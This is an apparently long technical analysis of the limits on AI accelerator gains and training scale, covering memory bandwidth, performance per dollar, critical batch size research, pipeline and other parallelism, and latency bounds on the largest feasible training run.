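Accelerators may also run out of ways to improve at the work they do cover. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) examined how much of accelerators' past gains came from better design and how much from better transistors. They used the datasheets of thousands of chips to model what each generation of transistors contributes to any design. Dividing a chip's total gain by that contribution leaves the part due to specialisation, which they found was growing more slowly. Because specialised designs had depended heavily on having more transistors, they expected progress to hit a "wall" as the number of transistors on a chip stopped growing.

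A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, gives two of the reasons for these limits. Some calculations are so simple and fixed that a reasonable first design leaves little to improve. Bitcoin mining, for example, repeats one function, and its chips changed little after a few one-time improvements. Other tasks, such as drawing graphics, gain mainly from more processing units on each chip, so they depend on transistor counts and eventually run into the power limits that cause dark silicon.

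Both reasons seem to apply to neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix multiplication and gain from more parallel units. A similar division for NVIDIA's chips shows how the prediction has fared. The A100 of 2020 performs 312 trillion operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers, and Rubin, in 2026, performs 35 quadrillion on four-bit numbers. That 112-fold gain has three parts:

- Rubin has 6.2 times as many transistors.
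- It performs 2.1 times as many sixteen-bit operations per transistor, partly because of a faster clock.
- It performs 8.75 times as many four-bit operations as sixteen-bit ones.

With the number format unchanged, the gain per transistor is about 13% a year. This may understate what designers achieved, since they prioritised four-bit arithmetic and could have built a better sixteen-bit chip with the same transistors. Even so, the figure supports Fuchs and Wentzlaff's view that design alone yields modest gains once a chip suits its task.

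The predictions were less accurate for accelerators as a whole. Transistor budgets kept growing because NVIDIA used smaller transistors and also put two large pieces of silicon in one package. Neural networks also tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so designers could change the calculation itself. Designers of Bitcoin miners can't do this, because a hash with one wrong bit is worthless.

### What each source of gain has left

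Number formats can't get much shorter. Going from sixteen bits to four took two halvings, and two more would leave one bit per number. A four-bit number can take 16 values, a two-bit number can take four and a one-bit number can take two, so each halving makes it harder to keep a network accurate. The benefit also depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits the job. Halving the bits can make a multiplier about four times smaller, but it only halves the data the chip reads from memory.

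Sparsity has given NVIDIA's chips at most a twofold gain, by skipping half the weights. Skipping more would save more arithmetic, but if the remaining weights are scattered irregularly, the chip needs extra circuits to find them and feed them to the matrix hardware. Model developers have also found a way to skip weights in large blocks, which ordinary matrix hardware handles well. The model that Park and colleagues used skips more than 90% of its weights for any one token this way. This saves computation on existing chips and leaves less for a chip designed for sparsity to save.

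Complex instructions have little overhead left to remove. By Dally's estimates, arithmetic already accounts for 79% of the energy of a sixteen-bit matrix instruction, so eliminating everything else would improve its efficiency by a factor of at most 1.27. Some researchers and start-ups want to reduce the energy used by the arithmetic itself, with chips that multiply and add by combining electric currents or beams of light. If the arithmetic used no energy, the same instruction would use 4.8 times less energy. Reading from memory would use as much energy as before, and converting numbers into currents or light and back would offset part of the saving.

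Larger packages raise the performance of a "chip" without necessarily making computation cheaper. The machines that print chips can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at once, so a maker that wants more silicon has to join several pieces. Twice the silicon costs roughly twice as much to make and, at the same clock rate and voltage, uses about twice the power. Larger packages do help with work that needs frequent communication, because data travels faster within a package than between packages.

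Manufacturing is the remaining source. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, estimates its contribution with a version of Amdahl's law. The model divides a neural network's running time into steps limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by latency. For language models it uses shares of 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving a design from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area and makes it 2.165 times as fast, a gain of 14.5. The steps limited by latency gain about 2.6, if their speed rises with the square root of the available area. The steps limited by memory gain nothing, because a chip made with the older process could use the same memory. The whole job therefore speeds up by:

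1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

The same method gives a factor of 2.0 for the step from 12 to 7 nanometres, which leaves only 1.45 for the step from 7 to 3. For a wider set of neural networks, the figure is 1.3.

The 1.45 figure depends heavily on the assumption that memory bandwidth never changes. On the model's 7-nanometre chip, the steps limited by memory already take half the running time, so faster arithmetic can't help much. If that chip instead had enough bandwidth to bring the shares back to 64%, 26% and 10%, the same formula would give about 2.2 for the move to 3 nanometres. A designer who also buys better memory therefore gains more from better manufacturing, although 2.2 is still far below the 4.7-fold gain in arithmetic.

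In a test, the model predicted that NVIDIA's A100 would run six networks 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor, the V100. The measured speedups were 1.2 to 2.2 times, and no network exceeded its prediction. So the model does not seem to underestimate the gains from new hardware, at least for that pair of chips.

Their estimates contradict Constantin's claim that transistors stopped getting cheaper in 2011. They put the cost per transistor at 3 nanometres at half the cost at 12. But the step from 5 nanometres to 3 cut the cost by only 4% and did not improve power at all.

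*Defying Moore* is much more hopeful about design. It describes a 12-nanometre chip called Galileo, which drops circuits that neural networks don't need and sends data to each unit before the unit requests it. The paper concludes that Galileo could outperform NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which are made at 7 and 5 nanometres. If so, NVIDIA's designs still leave a lot of room for improvement, contrary to what the accelerator wall suggests. But the comparison relies on modelling and simulation, and a finished product would also have to match the software that NVIDIA's customers already use.

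### Arithmetic has outgrown memory

Google's own accelerators show how hard it is to keep memory in step with arithmetic:

| TPU | Sixteen-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 46 | 600 | 77 |
| v3 | 123 | 900 | 137 |
| v4 | 275 | 1,228 | 224 |
| v5p | 459 | 2,765 | 166 |
| v7 | 2,300 | 7,370 | 312 |

From v2 to v7, the TPU's peak arithmetic rate rose 50-fold and its memory bandwidth about 12-fold. A program must therefore do four times as much arithmetic with each byte it reads to keep the chip busy. But the v5p has more bandwidth relative to its peak rate than the v4, so the gap is partly a choice about how much to spend on memory.

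Suppose a job on the TPU v2 spent half its time on steps limited by arithmetic and half on steps limited by memory. On the v7 it would run about 20 times as fast, and the memory steps would take 80% of the time. Another 50-fold gain in arithmetic speed alone would make the job less than 25% faster.

Agents depend on memory more than this example does. Yuan and colleagues found that decoding took 91 to 98.6% of the time their agents spent running the model, because the system kept its earlier processing of the text in memory and rarely had to repeat it. With few users at once, decoding speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is one reason several companies build chips specifically for decoding.

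Higher memory bandwidth doesn't help a program that must wait for one piece of data before it knows which piece to fetch next. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. It delivers about 15 times as much data per second on each channel as ordinary memory modules, but a single request takes as long or slightly longer, and the program must wait that long for each piece of data.

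### What a dollar buys

Prices show how far these limits have slowed progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36 to 66%), doubling about every 1.7 years.

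Cost-effectiveness also improved by 49% a year over the longer period from 2016 to 2025. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. On this measure, improvement in AI chips has not slowed the way it did for single processors after 2003.

Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that halves the bits and doubles the rate therefore shows no gain, so the 49% leaves out much of the benefit of smaller number formats. In other respects the figure is on the high side, because it uses the peak rates that makers advertise. The gain was probably smaller for work limited by memory.

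In comparing performance per dollar, Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, but NVIDIA's at what customers pay, including a large profit margin. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's H100, while NVIDIA's GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much. If competition reduced NVIDIA's margin, customers would get more computation per dollar without any improvement in the chips.

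Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most buyers were still ordering the H100 and its close relatives. It then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Measuring either period alone would have given a misleading picture of how much further specialised chips could improve.

Hennessy was more pessimistic in January 2026, judging that the first decade of specialised chips was nearly over and that the easy gains were "largely harvested". Further progress would need new algorithms, models and chip designs as well as better manufacturing.

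NVIDIA's *Building for the Rising Complexity of Agentic Systems with Extreme Co-Design* argues that agents need more tokens, longer texts and faster responses at the same time. NVIDIA proposes to meet these needs by designing its hardware and software together, which it calls "extreme co-design". The company sells complete systems, so it has an interest in this argument, but Amdahl's law supports part of it. When no single part takes up most of a job's time, a large gain requires speeding up several parts. If a job spends a third of its time each on arithmetic, memory and tools, making the arithmetic ten times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.4, while making all three twice as fast doubles its speed.

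### When specialisation pays

A designer must also decide how much of a chip to specialise. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, proposes a threshold for this decision. Lu divides the work into two parts. For a share S, more computation keeps improving the result, as when developers train a larger model. For the other 1 − S, more computation adds little, as when a graphics chip has already worked out which objects are visible in a scene.

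Suppose the designer gives a share x of the chip to specialised circuits, which do the second kind of work R times as efficiently as programmable ones. Lu assumes that the first kind can run only on the programmable part. Compared with a fully programmable chip, the running time is:

T = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x)

To find the threshold, start with no specialised circuits and convert a tiny share d of the chip. The work that suits them now takes (1 − S)(R − 1)d less time. The rest has less hardware to run on and takes Sd more. Converting that share pays only if (1 − S)(R − 1) is greater than S, which means:

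R > 1 / (1 − S)

If S is 90%, specialised circuits must be more than ten times as efficient to be worth including. If S is 95%, they must be more than 20 times as efficient. Even if the circuits are 100 times as efficient, with S at 90% the best design gives them 2.3% of the chip and runs the job only 5% faster. By Amdahl's law, they could never speed up the job by more than 11%, because they handle only a tenth of the work.

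The result depends on the assumption that work that keeps gaining from computation must stay on programmable hardware. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample, because larger models need more of it and specialised circuits do it very well. If specialised circuits run a share S of the work and the programmable part runs the rest, the threshold becomes R > 1/S. When S is 90%, specialised circuits need to be only 11% more efficient. If they are ten times as efficient, the best design gives them 44% of the chip and runs the job 2.8 times as fast.

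Lu largely avoids this objection by using "programmable" in an unusual sense, to mean any hardware that can absorb changes in the most important work of its time. A TPU counts as broadly programmable because it runs many kinds of neural network. Under that definition, the threshold applies to circuits for one particular model or one stage of a process, not to matrix hardware. The history of graphics chips gives Lu some support on such circuits. Graphics chips once had fixed circuits for lighting and texture, and makers replaced those with programmable ones as programmers found better ways to produce an image.

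The formula has no term for time, which may matter most to someone considering a chip for a single model. *Defying Moore* gives about 18 months as the typical time from detailed design to a working chip. A company that replaces its models every few months would therefore receive a chip built for a model it no longer uses, while one that expects to run the same model for years can recover its investment in the chip through lower running costs.

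## How large a training batch can usefully be, 2018 to 2026

The updates in a training run have to happen one after another, but extra chips can share the work of each update by splitting a larger batch. A run on two trillion tokens takes two million updates with batches of one million tokens, but only 200,000 with batches of ten million. With ten times as many chips, each larger update takes about as long as a smaller one did, so the run finishes in about a tenth of the time. This works only if each larger update improves the model about ten times as much as a smaller one, which is true only up to a certain batch size.

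### Gradient noise

Each training update uses a gradient, which lists how much a small change in each weight would change the model's error, or loss. The true gradient is an average over all the text the model could learn from. A batch gives only an estimate of it, and the random variation in this estimate between batches is called gradient noise. Averaging over B tokens divides the variance of the noise by B. Once the estimate is close to the true gradient, adding more tokens to the batch hardly changes it.

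McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived how much progress an update makes at each batch size. Let ε be the step size, or how far the update moves the weights along the estimated gradient. The loss is then expected to fall by:

εg − ½ε²(c + n/B)

The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction, where g is the squared length of the true gradient. The second term is what the update loses by overshooting. It depends on c, which measures how sharply the loss curves along the gradient, and on n/B, the effect of the noise. The best step size is g/(c + n/B), and with that step the loss falls by:

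(g²/2c) / (1 + (n/c)/B)

The most that one update could achieve, with an unlimited batch, is g²/2c. The ratio n/c is the gradient noise scale. In words:

progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The number of updates is therefore the minimum possible number times (1 + noise scale / batch size), and the data needed is the number of updates times the batch size. Suppose the noise scale is one million tokens and the run needs at least 100,000 updates and 100 billion tokens:

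| Batch size | Compared with noise scale | Updates | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | One tenth | 1,100,000 | 110 billion |
| 1 million | Equal | 200,000 | 200 billion |
| 10 million | Ten times | 110,000 | 1.1 trillion |

Moving from the first row to the second cuts the number of updates by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as much data. Moving from the second to the third cuts updates by a factor of only 1.8 and uses 5.5 times as much data. The middle row, where both updates and data are twice their minimum, shows what McCandlish and colleagues call the critical batch size.

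This trade-off has the same form as Amdahl's law. If each chip handles 10,000 tokens per update, a single chip in this example would need 10.1 million updates. At least 100,000 updates remain however many chips are added, so the serial fraction is about 1% and the speed-up cannot exceed 101. A hundred chips, enough for the middle row, give a speed-up of 50.5. Unlike the surplus processors in Amdahl's law, which sit idle, the extra chips here are fully occupied in estimating the gradient more precisely than the update needs. High utilisation therefore doesn't show that a large batch is worth the extra computation.

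### Experiments from 2018

To test the formula, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on images, text and games at many batch sizes. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the step size, separately for each one. They then counted the updates and examples each run needed to reach a given level of performance. These are some of the results:

| Task | Critical batch size, early in training | Critical batch size, average | Noise scale, average |
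|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (images) | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| ImageNet photographs (images) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Language model (tokens) | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one player a side (frames) | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The trade-off between updates and data mostly followed the predicted curve. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size, where the curve bends, less precisely, usually to within a factor of ten. It was most useful for distinguishing tasks whose critical batch sizes differ by a factor of thousands. The critical batch size rises during training because the gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the noise stays about the same.

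Harder tasks had noisier gradients. The noise scale was 24 million frames for the full version of Dota 2, a video game with five players a side. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) concluded that ever larger batches would probably become useful, "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems". The measurements support only the weaker claim that the limit rises as tasks get harder.

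Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) relied less on theory. For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, they trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, data set and training algorithm, usually trying about 100 settings at each batch size. Wherever they charted the number of updates needed against batch size, they found the same pattern. At first, doubling the batch halved the number of updates, then the savings shrank, and finally larger batches saved nothing.

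The largest useful batch size varied enormously. The transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, could benefit from larger batches than the LSTM, an older kind. Training algorithms with momentum, which carry over part of each update into the next, could benefit from much larger batches than those without it, though momentum made no difference with small batches.

When Shallue and colleagues tuned the training settings properly for each batch size, they found no evidence that large batches produce worse models. Some earlier researchers had reported that they do. Shallue and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to studies that had tuned the learning rate for one batch size and set it by a rule of thumb for the rest, or had allowed every run the same amount of data. With the same amount of data, a large batch gets fewer updates, so the model may not have finished learning.

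### Model size and data size

Language models have grown in both weights and training data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of these two changes on the critical batch size, which they defined as the batch size that needs 20% more data than a small batch to reach the same loss. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights.

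When model and data grew together, at about 20 tokens per weight, the critical batch size grew as model size to the power 0.47. By the paper's formula, it rises from about 0.5 million tokens for a model with 151 million weights to 1.3 million for one with 1.2 billion. When only the model grew and the data stayed at about three billion tokens, the exponent fell to 0.087, and the same eightfold increase in weights raised the critical batch size by just 20%. Training a model of fixed size for longer raised it about as much as increasing both model and data.

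Later work on language models also finds that data matters more than model size:

| Source | What grows | Exponent of critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, experiments | Model and data together | 0.47 |
| Zhang and colleagues, experiments | Model only | 0.087 |
| Fits cited by Merrill and colleagues | Data | About 0.5 |
| Merrill and colleagues, experiments | Model only, from 1 to 7 billion weights | About 0 |

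*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, described below. The first two exponents differ because the first includes the effect of the extra data. Subtracting one from the other leaves about 0.38 for data alone. With exponents of 0.38 to 0.5, ten times the data makes the critical batch size only 2.4 to 3.2 times larger, so longer runs still need more sequential updates. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of updates needed at each batch size depends mostly on the amount of data.

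These results do not necessarily contradict Shallue and colleagues, who found that larger data sets did not consistently allow larger batches. Shallue and colleagues varied the size of a data set that the model could go through many times, while Zhang and colleagues varied how long the model trained on new text. A longer run reaches a lower loss, where the gradient is smaller compared with the noise, so larger batches are more useful. McCandlish and colleagues had found in 2018 that model size had little effect on the useful batch size once they compared models at the same loss.

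Zhang and colleagues give theoretical reasons for both findings. Once a network is wide enough, widening it further barely changes the path its training follows, so the critical batch size stops changing. For data, they analysed a much simpler problem, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy measurements. When noise is the main source of error in that problem, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data. The exponent depends on the problem, so the theory explains why the critical batch size grows with data but doesn't predict the value 0.47.

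Definitions also matter when comparing actual batch sizes. By the 2018 formula, a run uses 20% more than the minimum data at a fifth of the critical batch size, so the two definitions can give critical sizes that differ by a factor of five. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) uses a third approach, comparing the best loss after a fixed 10.4 billion tokens. Batches of 256,000 to one million tokens gave losses within 0.001 of each other, and two million came within 0.004, so the paper places them all below the critical size. For that much data, the fit by Zhang and colleagues gives a critical size of about 0.9 million tokens. The two results can both be right, because loss falls slowly late in a run and a small difference in loss can take a lot of data to make up.

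Separate research looks for the batch size that gives the best model for a fixed budget. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes this size from the critical batch size. In the 2018 formula, smaller batches always use less data, so the best batch would be a single token. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* proposes a formula in which the best batch can be larger.

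### Raising the batch size during a run

Merrill and colleagues measured how the critical batch size changes during a training run. They took copies of OLMo 1B and 7B, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at many points in their training. They trained each copy on another two billion tokens at several batch sizes, and took the critical batch size to be the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. For both models, it started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens.

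The noise scale of the same models underestimated the useful batch size by several orders of magnitude. The simple version that researchers usually compute assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction and that each update follows the gradient directly. Developers normally train language models with Adam, which instead adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. But the noise scale had worked well for the small language model of 2018, which also used Adam, so Adam alone may not explain the failure.

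The levelling off is hard to reconcile with a critical batch size that keeps growing with the data. The average over a whole run can keep rising for a while after the critical batch size levels off, because the small early values count for less and less, but it can't rise above that level. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their curve is consistent with square-root growth. The answer strongly affects how large a run can get before the number of updates makes it too slow.

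Because the limit is low at first, developers can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1B model on 608 billion tokens this way, raising the batch from 4.2 to 8.4 and then 16.8 million tokens. They compared it with two runs at fixed batch sizes. After a final stage of 50 billion tokens, the results were:

| Batch size | Updates saved | Loss | Error on test answers |
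|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million throughout | 0% | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| Raised in steps | 43% | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 16.8 million throughout | 75% | 2.551 | 1.019 |

The last column measures how poorly the model predicts the correct answers to test questions. All three losses lie within 0.01 of each other, the tolerance the group used to define the critical batch size. By that standard, the large fixed batch did no harm, and it saved the most updates. Smaller batches did better on the test answers, but only by 1 to 2%. Raising the batch in steps clearly works, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it beats using a large batch from the start.

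*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a more recent run with even larger batches. It trained a model with 23 billion weights, about three billion of them active for each token, on 2.07 trillion tokens. The batch size rose in steps from about one million tokens to 25 million, with the last increase after 1.375 trillion tokens. The remaining third of the data took about 28,000 updates; at the original batch size it would have taken about 660,000. The developers chose this schedule without proof that it was the limit, so it shows what batch sizes are practical but not where the critical size lies. Companies with the strongest models rarely publish their batch sizes.

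### Optimisers that use larger batches

An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into updates. Larger batches give more precise gradients, which help more when the optimiser can use the precision to take a better step. This is why momentum helped only with large batches in the 2018 experiments. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

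*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compares Muon with AdamW, a common version of Adam, on models with 500 million weights. Muon generally needed fewer updates to reach the same loss. This alone does not show that Muon has a larger critical batch size. If it needed 30% fewer updates at every batch size, it would be faster, but larger batches would stop helping at the same point as with AdamW. The paper also warns against reading the critical size from a bend in the curve, because a bend marks the end of perfect scaling only if each doubling of the batch had halved the updates until then.

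*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) derives a critical batch size for Muon that depends on gradient noise and the optimiser's settings. It defines this as the size that needs the least total computation, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. The paper also cites large-scale experiments in which Muon stayed efficient as batches grew. Muon therefore probably raises the limit on useful batch size, but by an uncertain factor.

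### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own responses. It generates several for each problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes responses like the successful ones more likely. A long response may receive only one score, whereas in ordinary training every token provides a correction. McCandlish and colleagues expected tasks with such infrequent feedback to have noisier gradients and therefore larger useful batches.

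Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on mathematics problems with a model of 30 billion weights. They kept the hardware the same, raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and recorded when each run reached a score of about 77%:

| Responses per update | Updates | Responses needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
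| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Larger batches cut the number of updates in exact proportion up to 8,192 responses. Beyond that, the model needed 60% more data. The counts are approximate because the group compared scores only at widely spaced points. In a second experiment, with a different model and training method, the proportional reduction ended between 2,048 and 4,096 responses. The limit therefore depends on the task and method, as it does in ordinary training.

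Adjusting the learning rate was essential. When the group doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more data and took 16.9 hours instead of 11.9. Someone who ran only that comparison would have concluded that the critical batch size was very small.

*Two Clocks* (2026) estimates the critical batch size from two runs. If a batch eight times as large needs R times as many responses, the critical size is (8 − R)/(R − 1) times the smaller batch. For the runs with 2,048 and 16,384 responses, R is 1.6 and the estimate is about 22,000 responses. For the runs with 1,024 and 8,192, R is 1 and the formula gives no limit, so such estimates need more precise counts. The paper also finds that the critical size falls as the learning rate rises, which agrees with how the noise scale behaved in 2018.

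Reinforcement learning is also limited by how efficiently the chips can generate responses. Larger batches keep the chips busier during decoding, which explains why the time fell from 11.9 to 8.4 hours for the same amount of data. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses made collecting them take only 1.53 times as long, while the time to update the weights doubled. By 4,096 responses, generation speed had almost stopped improving.

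These runs needed very few updates, but each update took from about six minutes with the smallest batch in the table to more than two hours with the largest. More chips could shorten the large updates by generating more responses at once, but could do much less to speed up the decoding of a single long response. Li and colleagues reduced the waiting by letting unfinished responses continue across updates, so parts of some responses were generated with slightly older weights.

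## The largest training run that delays between chips allow

Enlarging batches stops helping beyond a certain size, so a training run needs a minimum number of updates. Each update also takes a minimum time, because chips need time to start each calculation and to pass on the result. Multiplying the two gives the shortest time the run could take, however many chips it used. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses this minimum time to estimate the largest run that could finish in three months. It also estimates the smaller size at which chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data. Both estimates depend on how developers divide the work among chips.

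### Four ways to divide training

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | What it has to exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the network and part of the batch | Gradients for all the weights, once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each layer's weight matrices | Partial results, after every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output for each token, when it moves on to another group's layers |
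| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | The numbers for each token, on the way to its expert |

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses one or a few of them for each token.

With data parallelism, the copies of the model have to add up their gradients so that they all make the same update. Each copy receives about two numbers per weight, one during the adding and one when the total comes back, whatever the batch size. Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent exchanges, so developers usually keep it within groups of chips joined by very fast links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Pipeline parallelism sends the least data.

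Large runs combine these methods because each method's traffic grows with the number of ways it divides the work, while the number of chips is the product of those numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, an open language model. Its developers made 64 copies, divided the layers of each copy into eight groups and split each layer among eight GPUs, which takes 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. If only network traffic mattered, the best way to use 16 times as many chips would be to double the number of copies, double the number of layer groups and split each layer among four times as many GPUs.

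### Idle time in a pipeline

Layers have to run in order, so if a whole batch goes through eight groups of layers in one piece, seven groups are idle at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches. When the first group has finished with one microbatch, it passes it on and starts the next. With P groups and m microbatches, the last group waits P − 1 steps for its first microbatch and then works for m steps, so:

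idle share = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With eight groups of chips, the share of time spent idle is 47% with eight microbatches and 18% with 32. Giving each group several separate sets of layers reduces it further, because each microbatch then goes through the pipeline several times. With four sets per group and 32 microbatches, the idle share falls from 18% to 5%, but the groups exchange about four times as much data.

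A newer schedule can remove all the idle time. On the backward pass, a group has to send the error back to earlier layers quickly, but it can compute the gradients of its own weights later, when it would otherwise be idle. The schedule needs at least 2P − 1 microbatches and about twice as much memory. Splitting a batch into more microbatches also makes each one smaller, and a chip normally has to read its weights from memory again for each.

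### The shortest possible update

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify a language model to a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each. An update has to go through them all twice, once forward and once backward. (The weight gradients take further multiplications, but the rest of the backward pass doesn't have to wait for them.) However finely the chips divide a multiplication, it takes some minimum time to start it and combine the results. This gives:

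minimum time per update = 4 × layers × delay

They put the delay at nine microseconds. They found that even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, and they allowed about as much again for the network. At that delay, an update to a model with 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

The number of updates is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens per weight, a rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, and batches of four million tokens. Their largest three-month run follows in four steps:

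1. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds.
2. With four million tokens per update, the run gets through 8.8 quadrillion tokens.
3. At 20 tokens per weight, that is the right amount for a network with 440 trillion weights.
4. Training takes six FLOPs per weight per token, or about 2 × 10^31 FLOPs in total.

The same steps in one formula are:

largest run = 0.3 × (batch size × training time / (4 × layers × delay))² FLOPs

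The expression in brackets is the number of tokens the run has time to process. It is squared because more tokens also call for a larger network, and the computation is proportional to the number of tokens times the size of the network. Doubling the batch size therefore quadruples the largest possible run, as does halving the number of layers or allowing six months instead of three. Cutting the delay to a tenth makes the largest run 100 times as big.

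Amdahl's law applies here even though the job grows with the machine. Gustafson's reply assumed that serial work stays about the same as the job grows, but in training the serial work grows too. A run with 100 times the computation has ten times the weights and ten times the tokens, so with the same batch size it needs ten times as many sequential updates.

The result also depends on the rule of 20 tokens per weight. Many developers train smaller networks for longer, because smaller networks are cheaper to run once trained. With 200 tokens per weight and everything else unchanged, the largest run would be a tenth as big, since the same number of updates would train a much smaller network. In practice a smaller network would have fewer layers, which would offset part of this reduction.

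### Where chips start to wait for data

Chips begin to lose time moving data in training runs well below 2 × 10^31 FLOPs. If a developer doubles both the weights and the training tokens, the computation quadruples, and finishing in the same time takes four times as many chips. But with the same batch size, each update involves only twice as much computation. Each chip therefore gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication, and smaller pieces require moving more data for each operation.

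With eight-bit numbers, an H100 needs about 300 multiply-and-adds per byte of memory traffic to stay busy. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-and-adds and moves 3n² bytes, so n must be at least about 900.

Links between machines are slower still. If a machine with eight H100s holds a d × d block of weights and works on b tokens at a time, then for each layer it does 6d²b multiply-and-adds and receives 8db numbers from other machines. Its peak is about 4 × 10^15 multiply-and-adds a second, but it can receive only 2 × 10^11 sixteen-bit numbers a second, so d must be at least 26,400 for the arithmetic to take as long as the communication. Its memory speed requires b to be about 590.

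These two conditions limit how many machines can usefully share a run. With 100 layers and batches of four million tokens, the largest network the machines can train in three months at full speed has about 13 trillion weights. The run would take about 300,000 machines, or 2.5 million H100s, and use 2 × 10^28 FLOPs.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a simulation that searches for the best combination of the four methods. They placed the limit where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For networks without experts, the limit was 3 × 10^27 FLOPs for NVIDIA's V100, 3 × 10^28 for the A100 and 2 × 10^28 for the H100. The newer H100 has a lower limit than the A100 because its arithmetic speed grew more than its memory and network speeds.

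Beyond this limit, extra chips still help, but each adds less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do about five times as much work. At 2 × 10^31 FLOPs, the delay sets the limit and extra chips add nothing.

### Faster links and larger batches

The simulation also shows how much better hardware could move the point at which utilisation drops:

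| Hardware | Ordinary networks (FLOPs) | Mixture-of-experts (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in machines of eight | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Unlimited network speed and a tenth of the delays | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

Faster links help more than shorter delays, but combining them raises the limit about 2,500-fold, far more than either alone. The paper's conclusion gives a more cautious estimate, that better links might gain a factor of 100 at most.

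Cutting the delay tenfold is hard because it would bring the delay to 0.9 microseconds, only several times as long as a single read from a GPU's main memory. Epoch AI also reports that delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of GPU hardware.

Larger batches could raise the limit considerably. The simulation assumes the usable batch size grows with the sixth root of the computation. Epoch AI puts the limit at 3 × 10^30 FLOPs with the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues measured, and at 3 × 10^33 with growth close to the cube root, which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its models. But if batches start at four million tokens at 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, growth at DeepSeek's rate implies about eight billion tokens per batch at the limit, more than 300 times the largest batch in the previous section. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this case rather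 optimistic.

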